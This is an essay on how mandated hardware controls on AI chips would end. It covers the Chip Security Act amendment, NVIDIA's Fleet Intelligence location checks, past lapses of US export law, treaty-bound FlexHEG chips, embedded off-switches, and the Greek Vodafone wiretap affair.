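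Huizenga's amendment does not name an operator for the landmark servers or explain what would make a server "trusted". It is clearer that Commerce may receive the data. The department could verify the location of any exported product and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. It could also require information for that record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the product. In the August 2025 draft, only companies with export licences had to supply this information, and the drafters had asked in a margin note what the record should contain.

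NVIDIA already has a system of this kind, a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as an optional tool for customers. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small part of the millions that NVIDIA has sold.

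Fleet Intelligence estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free managed service and says the project is open source. "Managed" suggests that NVIDIA operates the service and sees the data before any official does. If Commerce accepted this tool as a chip security mechanism, NVIDIA, which holds the chips' signing key, would also run the location checks.

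### What the text provides about endings

Neither the August 2025 draft nor the June 2026 amendment has a sunset clause. Neither requires anyone to remove a mechanism, tell owners that it is no longer compulsory, delete the location record or give up a key.

Another measure in the same package, the AI OVERWATCH Act, does have a time limit. It would extend a ban on exporting the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern for 18 months, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). An export ban leaves nothing in a device, so companies can start selling again when it expires. The Chip Security Act needs rules for how it ends more than the ban does, because it could put a lasting function into chips all over the world.

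The June text limits how long Commerce has to add requirements. Within two years of enactment, and then once a year for three more years, Commerce must assess whether to improve the mechanisms. It then has two years from completing "the assessment" to require any improvements. If that phrase covers each annual assessment, a law enacted in December 2026 would let Commerce impose new mechanisms until about December 2033. A mechanism imposed on the last day would have no end date of its own. The June text lets Commerce decide not to require an improvement it has identified, whereas the August draft made it require every one.

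The amendment has no provision for ending early, but it lets Commerce waive any of its requirements. To do so, Commerce would have to consult three other departments and find that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that Commerce's other export powers had not solved the problem of competing foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice, compared with seven in the August draft. A waiver would lift only the legal requirement, so a company that had already shipped the firmware could leave it running.

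One clause provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing makes it work only in permitted places. The section therefore does not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, but it also does not forbid Commerce from requiring one under another power or a company from building one. A neighbouring clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers.

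A court might still treat the clause as evidence that Congress did not want Commerce to use this section for kill switches. But the annual assessments must cover ways to prevent tampering, and may cover any other method of preventing "unauthorized use", which could easily include disabling a stolen chip. The drafters could have written an outright ban in one sentence, but neither version contains one.

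The June text also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. This makes compliance cheaper and lets companies add the checks to existing chips through an update. It also makes the checks harder to remove permanently, because a later signed update can restore them.

A court is less likely to strike down this rule than the broadcast flag, because Congress would have expressly given Commerce the power to issue it. The FCC never had express power to impose the broadcast flag. The June text also applies a provision of existing export law that exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency. The law would more likely end because Congress repealed or replaced it.

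### A duty that starts in 2028 and ends in 2033

Suppose the president signs the defence bill in December 2026 with the June text in it. Commerce issues its rule a year later, and the duty takes effect at the start of 2028. In 2030 an imaginary cloud company in Malaysia buys 10,000 NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA has chosen location checks as its mechanism and built them into the chips' firmware, and its servers ping the chips every day. In June 2033 Congress repeals the section without adding any terms.

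Once this section ends, Commerce no longer has to require mechanisms on new exports, and exporters no longer have to supply them under it. Commerce also loses its specific authority to keep a record of each chip's location. Any duty to report failed checks ends too, if the regulation that created it had no other legal basis. Under the general savings clause, Commerce could still penalise a company that broke the rule in 2032. The Malaysian company may never have had a direct duty to keep the check running, because the amendment lets Commerce decide whom the rule binds.

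Each of the 10,000 chips still has the firmware that answers pings and the secret key that signs the answers. If NVIDIA switches off its servers, the chips will receive no pings but will keep working, because the check is fail-open. A fail-closed check would slow or stop them.

NVIDIA can still sign firmware for the chips. It could remove the location function, leave it alone, or sign a release that stops the chip after a missed ping. The last option would turn a reporting function into a kill switch without new hardware. The Malaysian company could refuse to install the release, but would then miss the security fixes that came with it. The US government might ask a court to compel NVIDIA's help, as it did with Apple.

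The chip's owner would be better off if NVIDIA had used a program on the server, as with Fleet Intelligence, instead of the chip's firmware. The owner could read the published code and uninstall the program on the day of the repeal. Such a program is weaker against smugglers because they could uninstall it too, though a chip that stops reporting might at least prompt an inspection.

The location data would probably also remain after the repeal. By 2033 Commerce could hold five years of records on who used which chips and where, and the amendment sets no date for deleting them. NVIDIA might hold more detailed records.

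Other export law would still apply. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require a licence to export advanced chips, attach conditions to the licence, and control where the chips go afterwards. Repealing the tracking law would not by itself make it lawful for the Malaysian company to send its chips to China in 2034. If its export licence required it to run location checks, that condition would remain until Commerce lifted it. Commerce could probably put the same condition in new licences.

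In November 2026 Commerce began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, under rules meant to stop Chinese firms from using restricted chips remotely. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. Congress had not yet passed any tracking law when the executive said this. Location checks could therefore continue through licence conditions and NVIDIA's own terms of sale even if a repeal in 2033 ended Commerce's obligation to require mechanisms.

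### When US export law lapsed before

US export controls have previously remained in force for years after their statute expired. The Export Administration Act of 1979 expired in August 1994, and Congress did not restore it until November 2000. It expired again in August 2001 and stayed lapsed until August 2018. For about 23 of those 24 years, the main US law on exporting civilian goods with military uses was not in force.

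Exporters would hardly have noticed when the Export Administration Act expired, because they went on applying to the same bureau for the same licences. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president regulate dealings with foreign countries after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. In 1994 President Clinton declared that foreigners' unrestricted access to US goods and technology without the Export Administration Act was such a threat, and he ordered the existing regulations to continue. President Bush did the same in 2001, and presidents renewed the emergency every year after that. The encryption limits that Commerce enforced in the late 1990s rested on this emergency authority.

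The emergency law used as a substitute carried lower penalties for much of the period, and the bureau's investigators had to become deputy marshals to make arrests. But the lapses show that an expiry may change little when officials want a control to continue and can use another statute. If a chip designer heard on the day a law expired that the rules would continue under emergency powers, it would probably leave its location servers running.

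Congress ended this arrangement with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, passed as part of that year's defence bill. The Act repealed most of the 1979 law, kept existing regulations and licences in force, and gave Commerce permanent authority. If the Chip Security Act ended, a president would not need to declare an emergency, because Commerce could use this permanent statute, which is easier to use and harder to challenge than emergency powers.

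In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court read the emergency law more narrowly, holding that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling probably would not have stopped the presidents who kept export controls going, because the law expressly lets a president prevent or prohibit exports. It might matter if a future president used emergency powers to order a chip designer to build or keep a particular function. The law does not mention product design, so the designer could argue that ordering the function, like imposing a tariff, requires a separate power that Congress never gave. The government would have a stronger legal case if it made the function a condition for permission to export.

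Expiry also differs from repeal. In 1994 and 2001, Congress let its export control law expire without deciding that it no longer wanted the controls. If Congress voted in 2033 to end location checks, a president who restored them by emergency order would be acting against its recent decision, and courts generally give presidents less leeway in such cases. Expiry may therefore be a weaker way than repeal to end a built-in control, unless the drafters state that no other law may revive it.

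### Sponsors, chipmakers and China

The sponsors' main argument is that smuggling is real and that the government often cannot tell where chips go after export. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, conceded the first point. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports the bill, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", as Faisal reported. To offer exporters something in return, the sponsors ask Commerce in both of Huizenga's drafts to consider looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms.

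That offer could make a later repeal harder. If Commerce let more countries buy advanced chips because it could check where the chips were, officials would have a good reason to keep the checks after the law ended, and buyers might prefer the checks to a return to the older limits.

Industry groups opposed the bill. Rehman assumes that pressure from them, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, led Congress to lengthen the deadlines. That is a guess, but the later text does accommodate chipmakers in several ways. It exempts factories that make chips to other companies' designs. It also orders Commerce to study what improved mechanisms would cost, whether they would slow the chips down and whether they would create new security flaws. These are reasonable concerns, and the one about security flaws would remain after a repeal, because the flawed firmware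 would still be on the chips even if nobody used it.

NVIDIA's position has shifted, at least in public. In August 2025 it argued that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors and that adding them would help hackers. By November 2026 it was itself requiring location checks from some customers and offering to work with Congress against smuggling. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. The written statement did not mention the Chip Security Act.

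NVIDIA had been more positive in private, telling Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report that Newsroom America summarised in November 2026. This does not directly contradict NVIDIA's public view, since a feasible requirement can still be undesirable, but it weakens any claim that location checks cannot work. NVIDIA's objection to kill switches is also compatible with Fleet Intelligence, which reports a chip's location but does not disable the chip. Because NVIDIA controls the signing key, customers have to trust it to keep location reporting separate from disabling.

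In the same statement of August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, compared proposals for built-in controls with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the Clinton administration announced in 1993. Each Clipper chip had its own key, split between the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, and an office of the Treasury. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves to decrypt calls. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat this access while still using the encryption, and few people outside government bought the phones. The comparison is a good argument against kill switches, which also give an outsider power over a device's main function. It is a weaker argument against location checks, because a ping does not reveal the data a chip is processing and requires no store of customers' decryption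 keys. Supporters of the bill can fairly reject the comparison on that ground, but the way Clipper ended still sets a bad precedent for such programmes. NIST did not withdraw the standard until October 2015, about two decades after the project failed, and there appears to be no public record of what the two agencies did with the keys.

The Chinese government raised the same worry from the buyer's side. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by US experts that NVIDIA's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips was already mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. In July 2026, when members of Congress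 moved to add the three chip measures to the defence bill, Beijing objected again and called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The regulator had an interest in discouraging Chinese companies from relying on American chips, and it published no evidence that the H20 contained such a function. But a buyer in China or Malaysia has no easy way to rule one out, since attestation identifies the firmware release but not what the firmware does. Repealing the Chip Security Act would not remove the worry about what NVIDIA could make a chip do, because NVIDIA would still hold the signing key.

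## AI chips bound by a treaty that ends

If Congress repealed the Chip Security Act, NVIDIA alone could still change what its exported chips do. Some researchers want to divide that power over chips covered by an international AI treaty, so that the chips accept new rules only after several governments have signed them. No such treaty exists. Requiring shared approval would protect each government from the others while a treaty lasted. After the treaty ended, the same requirement could leave the chips under rules that no government could lift alone, or stop the chips from working.

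### A processor that enforces rules

The most detailed proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. It adds a small separate computer, the guarantee processor, between an AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe the secret keys inside, and Petrie and colleagues suggest it could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

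The guarantee processor could produce signed statements about the chip's work, for example that a company trained a model with less than a stated amount of computation. It could also enforce rules, perhaps by blocking a large training run unless the model passed certain safety checks.

The proposal is for rival states that want to limit dangerous AI development but will not show each other their models. The guarantee processor would check and enforce the limits, which would otherwise require a third party that both sides trusted. Since nobody can predict which rules advanced AI will need, the rules would be in firmware that signed updates can replace.

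### How governments would change the rules

*Part III* of the FlexHEG series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic scheme for updating the chip's rules. The device's assemblers store the public keys of several approvers in its guarantee processor. The approvers, who would probably be major states or groups of states, must all sign each update before the chip accepts it. Each update expires after a set period, such as three months, which the device measures with its own clock. If the owner has not installed another update by then, the chip locks down.

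The unanimity rule prevents some states from writing rules against another, such as rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country. But it also lets the approver most willing to accept risk limit how strict the rules can be. The limited life prevents owners from escaping stricter rules by ignoring an update.

A limited life also means that every chip stops if the approvers cannot agree on the next update. One approver could threaten to withhold agreement to win concessions. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the life of the current rules without changing them.

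If one approver's signature is enough, a government could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three approvers must sign, any two can refuse and make demands of the third.

A device could also have a permanent baseline ruleset that it returns to when an update expires. The baseline, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, would be stricter than the normal rules but would always allow some computing. It might permit anything on a small cluster of chips, along with particular workloads that the authorities had already approved as safe.

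The idea was more prominent in an earlier version of the proposal. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggested that every chip could permanently allow a return to rules that limited only cluster size. By 2025 Aarne and Petrie considered such a baseline very hard to build into early versions. Petrie and Aarne add that nobody could fix a security flaw in the baseline without the owners' cooperation.

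Another option is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. The approvers could achieve this by making updates optional, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. However, the approvers could not then force owners to install security fixes.

### A treaty that ends on 1 March

Suppose A, B and C are the approvers under a treaty. On 1 January they sign rules that expire after 90 days, and every owner installs them the same day. The treaty ends on 1 March. This example is an inference from the FlexHEG design and does not come from Aarne and Petrie.

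Nothing happens to the chips when the treaty ends on 1 March, because they track how long the rules last, not the treaty. The rules expire on 1 April, and what happens to the chips then depends on how the designers configured them.

| Configuration | Result on 1 April | Signatures that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| No extension possible | The chips lock down | A, B and C, on a new update |
| One approver can extend | The chips lock down | A, B or C, on an extension |
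| Two approvers must extend | The chips lock down | Any two, on an extension |
| Fallback to a baseline | The chips run only what the baseline allows | A, B and C, on a new update |
| Optional updates | The chips carry on under the January rules | None needed |

If no extension is possible, three governments that have just ended their treaty have 31 days to agree on an update. If C refuses, its own chips stop along with everyone else's. That gives C a reason to cooperate, but a weak one if it has few AI chips.

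If one approver can extend the rules, A can sign on 31 March for another 90 days, until 30 June, and keep doing so indefinitely. The chips keep working under the January rules. A company in a country that is not an approver can use its chips only as long as at least one of the three governments keeps publishing extensions.

If two approvers must sign, A and B could extend the rules for themselves and keep the signed file from C. This might not work for long. The same file works on every chip unless the extension names individual chips, so C would need only one leaked copy.

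Under the fallback, a university with a small cluster might hardly notice the change, but a company that trains large models would lose the main use of its machines unless all three governments signed to restore it. Of the five configurations, only optional updates are fail-open, and even with them the January rules stay in the chips with no end date.

The extensions do not lift the rules, because they change only the rules' expiry date. Lifting the rules is a rule change, which requires signatures from A, B and C. Any one of them can therefore block the release of the chips, even though the treaty no longer gives it a say over the others. A might be legally free to resume large training runs, but the chips in its own data centres would not run them until B and C signed.

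The cleanest way to release the chips would be a final update that made each chip's owner its only approver. The design appears to allow this, since Petrie and Aarne describe updates that change who must sign later ones, and Petrie and colleagues mention that owners could set the rules. But A, B and C would all have to sign that final update too.

After the treaty ended, a ratchet would protect owners from new restrictions but would not remove the old ones. Aarne and Petrie imagine using one after a serious AI incident, starting with very strict rules that the approvers relax as they learn which workloads are safe. If that treaty ended early, the chips would be stuck with rules nearly as strict as the original ones.

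The rules would be easier to lift after the treaty ends if any two of the three approvers could change them, because A and B could then act without C. But A and B could also have used that power against C while the treaty was in force, which is why Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. The veto rule that makes states willing to join can therefore keep them bound by the rules after the treaty ends.

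Aarne and Petrie see the persistence of the rules as one of the design's main advantages, because no state could suddenly abandon the agreement. A state that makes its own chips could still leave gradually by producing new ones without guarantee processors, but the others would have time to react. This argument is good when one state wants to break a treaty that the rest still support, but much weaker when the treaty has ended for everyone. It also offers little to a state that has to import its chips.

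Petrie and colleagues also describe a voluntary commitment with an expiry date, which would end without another signature.

### When an approver gains by refusing

An approver would have the strongest reason to block a release if it had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because the controls would then bind only its rivals. Aarne and Petrie recognise that this danger exists during a treaty, and it would continue after the treaty ended.

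They use a simple model to estimate when a state would break an agreement. Two rivals each value the agreement at 1. Winning an uncontrolled AI race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth nothing. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability *d*. If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability *p*. The agreement is stable if

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

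Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *W* and 10% for *d*. With these values, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the state has more than a 74% chance of winning. They think quick detection could keep the state's chances below that level, because the other side would respond at once.

A rival whose chips are locked cannot respond at once. If that raised the first state's chance of winning to 90%, breaking the agreement would be worth about 1.2, compared with 1 for complying. The 90% is only an illustration, and the model is sensitive to its assumptions. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the chance of winning above which breaking the agreement is worth more than complying falls from 74% to 56%. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic.

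### Agreements that only verify

The alternative is a treaty under which the chips are used only for reporting. Companies would use the guarantee processor to prove what they had done, and governments would respond to violations by other means, probably by no longer complying themselves. Aarne and Petrie say that such an agreement adds no "directly restrictive capability", because owners know what they are being asked to prove and can refuse.

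Such a treaty would be much easier to leave, because on 1 March the owners could stop producing statements and their chips would keep working without anyone's signature.

This depends on owners being free to refuse updates, because a later update could make a reporting device restrictive, as it could with NVIDIA's location checks. Petrie and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone worried about such abuse configure the devices for verification with no forced updates.

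The disadvantage is that the treaty could collapse very quickly, because each state would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could begin the prohibited training as soon as the treaty ended. Enforced rules would delay this, at least for states that had not found a way around them. Aarne and Petrie still think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, because neither side could gain a long lead by cheating. Such an agreement also avoids the problem of release, which seems a strong reason to prefer it wherever verification is good enough to address the danger.

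### An off-switch in the circuit

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a simpler control that would be harder to defeat. It has no rules about models or training and only stops a chip without current permission to run.

The designer would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a basic operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use the equivalent of about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working parts beside them.

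When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, and the owner sends these numbers to the authoriser, the office that holds the signing key. The authoriser signs a licence for each number. Each block checks the signature and adds the permitted amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. The owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the 128-bit random number will practically never repeat.

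Petrie chose a switch that needs regular approval because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip, which the thief could keep offline in a shielded room. This makes the chip fail-closed, meaning that it stops working when approvals stop. It would therefore stop for a lawful owner too if the authoriser shut down after a treaty ended.

In Petrie's design, the public key used to check licences is part of the circuit, so no firmware update can replace it. The authoriser can grant or refuse permission to run, but cannot use its key to give the chip a new function. After the treaty ended, FlexHEG approvers would keep far more power to change their chips through updates, but they could also sign one last update to free the chips, which Petrie's authoriser could not do.

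Destroying every copy of the signing key would permanently stop all the chips, and Petrie lists this as a possible attack. A very large final licence would free a simpler licensed chip, but here it would last only until the next power cut or repair, when the allowance would return to zero and the block would generate a new number. A chip that was switched off when the final licences were issued could not receive one, because it would not yet have generated the number to be signed.

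Publishing the key would free every owner to sign their own licences. It would also free anyone holding stolen or smuggled chips, and nobody could reverse it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. The authoriser could then also publish the key for one batch and keep the others secret, although a single batch might still contain both lawful and stolen chips.

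The remaining option is to keep the authoriser open. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers could issue licences at that rate, but somebody would have to fund and guard the office for as long as people used the chips, even though no treaty would require it.

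One of Petrie's alternative designs might offer a better way to end the control. Because random number generators are hard to inspect, some blocks could instead combine their own identity number with a counter that goes up with each licence. The authoriser could predict the resulting numbers, so it could sign a long series of future licences for each lawful owner's chips, hand them over and then destroy the key. Stolen chips would stay locked unless someone leaked their licences.

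Petrie proposes this design for security, not as a way to end a treaty. It allows about 2,000 licences per block, which Petrie considers enough for five years of daily use. If each licence carried a very large allowance, the chip could instead restart about 2,000 times. But the plan works only if the authoriser can predict the numbers for every block, and Petrie recommends mixing several designs on one chip to make the chip harder to attack.

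This conflict between security and release is hard to avoid. The FBI stopped needing Apple's help when an outside company found a way into the San Bernardino phone. Petrie's chip is meant to make that kind of workaround impractical on a large scale, and its protections apply equally to a thief and to an owner whose licensing office has closed.

A licensing scheme could slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal that would cut a chip without a valid licence to 1% of its normal performance. At that level, an owner might be able to recover data, but the chip would be little use for running a business.

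### If an approver state dissolves

Suppose that C breaks up into several countries while the treaty is in force. The chips identify C by its key, not by its government. In the sample code that Petrie and Aarne provide, a chip counts one valid signature from each approver on its list. Any successor country or thief with a copy of C's key could therefore sign as C.

If every copy of C's key were lost and every party had to sign changes, A and B could never change the rules again. If two signatures were enough, they could still extend the rules. They could have replaced C's key with a successor's through an ordinary update, but only while someone could still sign for C.

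The break-up of the Soviet Union raised a similar problem. In December 1991, there were strategic nuclear missiles in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, but the launch codes remained under central control in Moscow. Under an agreement signed in Minsk on 30 December, the Russian president would decide on any use of the weapons in agreement with the leaders of the other three states. This gave those leaders a political veto, but apparently no codes of their own to enforce it. The new Commonwealth of Independent States kept a joint military command until mid-1993, when Russia's defence ministry took over its remaining role in nuclear control. Ukraine claimed ownership of the weapons on its territory but never gained the ability to launch them, and it had sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996. The codes therefore stayed with the successor state that already had the command system.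 Unlike a licensed AI chip, a missile does not need regular approval to remain intact, so the successor states had several years to negotiate.

A FlexHEG treaty might allow only 90 days. Its drafters would need to name each approver's successor in advance, or let the remaining approvers replace a missing one. Letting the others choose a replacement weakens the veto, because approvers A and B might claim that approver C had ceased to exist when it had only changed its government.

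### Who would keep the keys

Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use an authoriser's key. They would store it in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for holding keys, and keep encrypted backups in different places. The backups would protect chip owners if the licensing office suffered a fire or an attack. They would also make it harder to prove, after a treaty ended, that the authoriser had destroyed every copy.

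Aarne and Petrie consider putting each approver's key inside a separate guarantee processor, which would number every update or extension it signed and would not sign two that conflicted. This would address the problem of a government secretly extending old rules, though the details need more research. After a treaty ends, a government might also be able to use the record to show that it had signed nothing since. They caution that such proof would probably need evidence from every device that held the key. Joint seals like those used in Iran would not help, because a key can be copied without breaking a seal.

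A different approach takes the decision away from governments. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose that the people affected by an AI agent should decide at regular intervals whether it may continue. Supporters and opponents would each contribute units of a special currency, and many small contributions would count for more than one large one. With enough support, the agent would receive a signed licence for a limited amount of computing.

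This scheme is also fail-closed. If the community stopped taking part, support would fall below the required minimum and the agent would get no more computing power. Someone would still have to hold the key that turned the result into a licence, and that person could misuse it. Chandra and colleagues limit their proposal to agents whose effects people can reverse, so it cannot replace a treaty on catastrophic risks.

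### How close these designs are to use

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale, from ones that governments could use now to speculative ones. FlexHEG and embedded off-switches are both in the third category, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, the lowest category. Open questions about this mechanism include how to manage the keys, who should choose the signatories and what to do when a signatory does not respond.

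The shared control that Ansari assessed covers permission to start a training run, and the FlexHEG scheme covers permission to change a chip's rules. Both have the same problem if a signatory does not respond. This could happen during an ordinary political dispute, so the engineers would have to solve it even for a treaty that nobody expected to end.

Ansari also questions Petrie's estimate of 40,000 transistors for a security block. That figure seems to leave little room for protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Larger blocks would make it harder to fit thousands of them on a chip, but would not necessarily make the design impractical, since the blocks take up so little of the chip.

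Some parts of FlexHEG have more precedent. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard for hardware that protects cryptographic keys. An enclosure for an AI chip would have to provide similar protection while letting out far more heat.

The team behind the 2024 interim report was building a demonstration model from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all of the proposal's security requirements. Petrie and Aarne later mentioned a prototype that monitors a chip's power use. It could help check a company's claims about its computing, but it does far less than a processor that enforces rules for several governments would.

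*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to slow AI chips down instead of stopping them. In a simulation of NVIDIA's A100 chip, reducing a memory-system resource to an eighth of its normal level cut performance by up to 80% on some tasks. A treaty could use such a mechanism to make an expired licence less disruptive, but nobody has yet built it into a chip.

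Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG hardware to their leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the new chips would take about four to eight years in total to replace them in that work. Ansari cites a similar estimate for on-chip controls in general, of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use.

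A treaty negotiated sooner would have to rely on simpler tools. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to combine security features already in AI chips with modified network equipment, and to use locks, seals and cameras for physical protection. Governments could agree that firmware changes need everyone's approval, but until the chips checked for several signatures, the manufacturer could make changes without that approval.

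## Whether a dormant control invites reuse: the Greek wiretaps and the wider argument

In 2004 and 2005, intruders used a wiretapping function in Vodafone Greece's network to target the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister. The function had arrived in a routine software upgrade, and Vodafone had not bought the system for managing it. Greece had not yet issued the rules that would have let its police use the function, so no legal authority had lapsed. But like a lapsed control, the function could work and had no authorised user.

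The Greek wiretaps are the best evidence for the argument that a dormant control invites reuse, but they support some of its claims much better than others.

### How the function reached the network

A phone exchange is a large computer that connects calls. Vodafone's exchanges came from the Swedish company Ericsson, which designed them to allow lawful wiretaps. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes two pieces of software for this. One runs in the exchange, where it copies a target's calls and sends the copy to a police line. The other is a management system, in which the phone company's staff enter each wiretap request that comes with a warrant. Both keep a list of taps. A tap that is on the exchange's list but not on the management system's list was probably set up illegally.

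In early 2003 Vodafone upgraded its exchanges to a release that contained the copying software, as Ericsson stated in a letter sent with the upgrade. Vodafone had not bought the management system, which was an optional extra. The copying function was inactive because Vodafone had not paid for the digital key that unlocked it, according to Neos Kosmos, which reprinted a 2015 investigation by the Greek newspaper Kathimerini. Vodafone's exchanges could therefore copy calls, but its staff had no ordinary way to start a tap or notice one.

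The Greek government wanted wiretaps in time for the Athens Olympics of August 2004, and the United States was pressing it to arrange them. In December 2003 the public order ministry met the country's three mobile phone companies to discuss how. A general election the following March made it impossible to issue the necessary presidential decree beforehand. In April the new minister, Giorgos Voulgarakis, told the companies that lawful interception was "just a matter of a week's preparation" on their part. The Games opened on 13 August without the decree, which took effect only on 10 March 2005, the day Vodafone's chief executive told the government about the illegal taps.

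### The taps and their discovery

The intruders installed their own software in three exchanges between 4 and 10 August 2004 and in a fourth that October. The software had about 6,500 lines of code and altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 modules in an exchange. It operated the copying function without the management system and hid its activity from Vodafone's technicians. When a target made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones.

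The targets included the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many calls anyone listened to.

On 24 January 2005, the intruders updated their software, and the update stopped some text messages from being delivered. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault. Ericsson's engineers examined routine copies of the exchange's memory and found a list of the tapped numbers, then the software. They told Vodafone on 4 March, and four days later its chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered the software's removal.

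Prevelakis and Spinellis criticise that decision because it almost certainly warned the intruders, who could then switch off the 14 phones before the police had traced them. The intruders may have known even earlier, since the article's timeline shows no calls from those phones after 4 March. Vodafone lost more of the evidence in July 2005, when it upgraded two servers without keeping a backup and erased records of who had logged in to the exchanges. It also destroyed the visitors' book for the building where somebody had made the faulty update.

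The Greek communications privacy authority, ADAE, fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006 for failing to protect its network. Vodafone said it would challenge the fine in court, according to The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps*, which put the number of tapped customers at 106. *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping* (Belic, 2007) reported that the telecoms regulator fined the company another €19.1 million in October 2007 for breaching privacy rules.

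Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's head of network planning, died the day after Koronias gave the order to remove the software. His family found him hanged in his flat. The first inquiry concluded that he had killed himself and that his death was causally linked to the wiretapping. In November 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a second inquiry had left serious inconsistencies in the forensic evidence unexplained (*Inadequate investigation into the death of a phone operator employee*, 2017). The Press Project reported that prosecutors opened a third inquiry that month and that it deemed the death a murder. Nobody has established whether Tsalikidis had any part in the taps or had discovered them.

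### An account in which permission did end

Investigators have never proved in court who the intruders were. ADAE concluded in 2006 that some stages of the operation must have involved Vodafone insiders, although Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of this. In 2011 ADAE found that somebody had later used a SIM card registered to the US embassy in one of the phones bought for the operation. A Greek magistrate issued an arrest warrant in February 2015 for a CIA officer who had worked at the embassy. In October 2016 a prosecutor proposed trying him for spying, according to Statewatch's *GREECE*. There appears to be no public record of a conviction.

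A former US intelligence official gave a fuller account anonymously to reporters for the Kathimerini investigation and The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015). The official said that the US National Security Agency (NSA) installed the taps with the Greek government's approval to look for terrorists during the Olympics, and promised to turn them off afterwards. According to the official, the NSA did turn them off, but "they didn't take it away and they turned it back on", this time to listen to Greek officials. The official said that the NSA had not told the Greek government, the US ambassador or the head of the CIA's Athens station.

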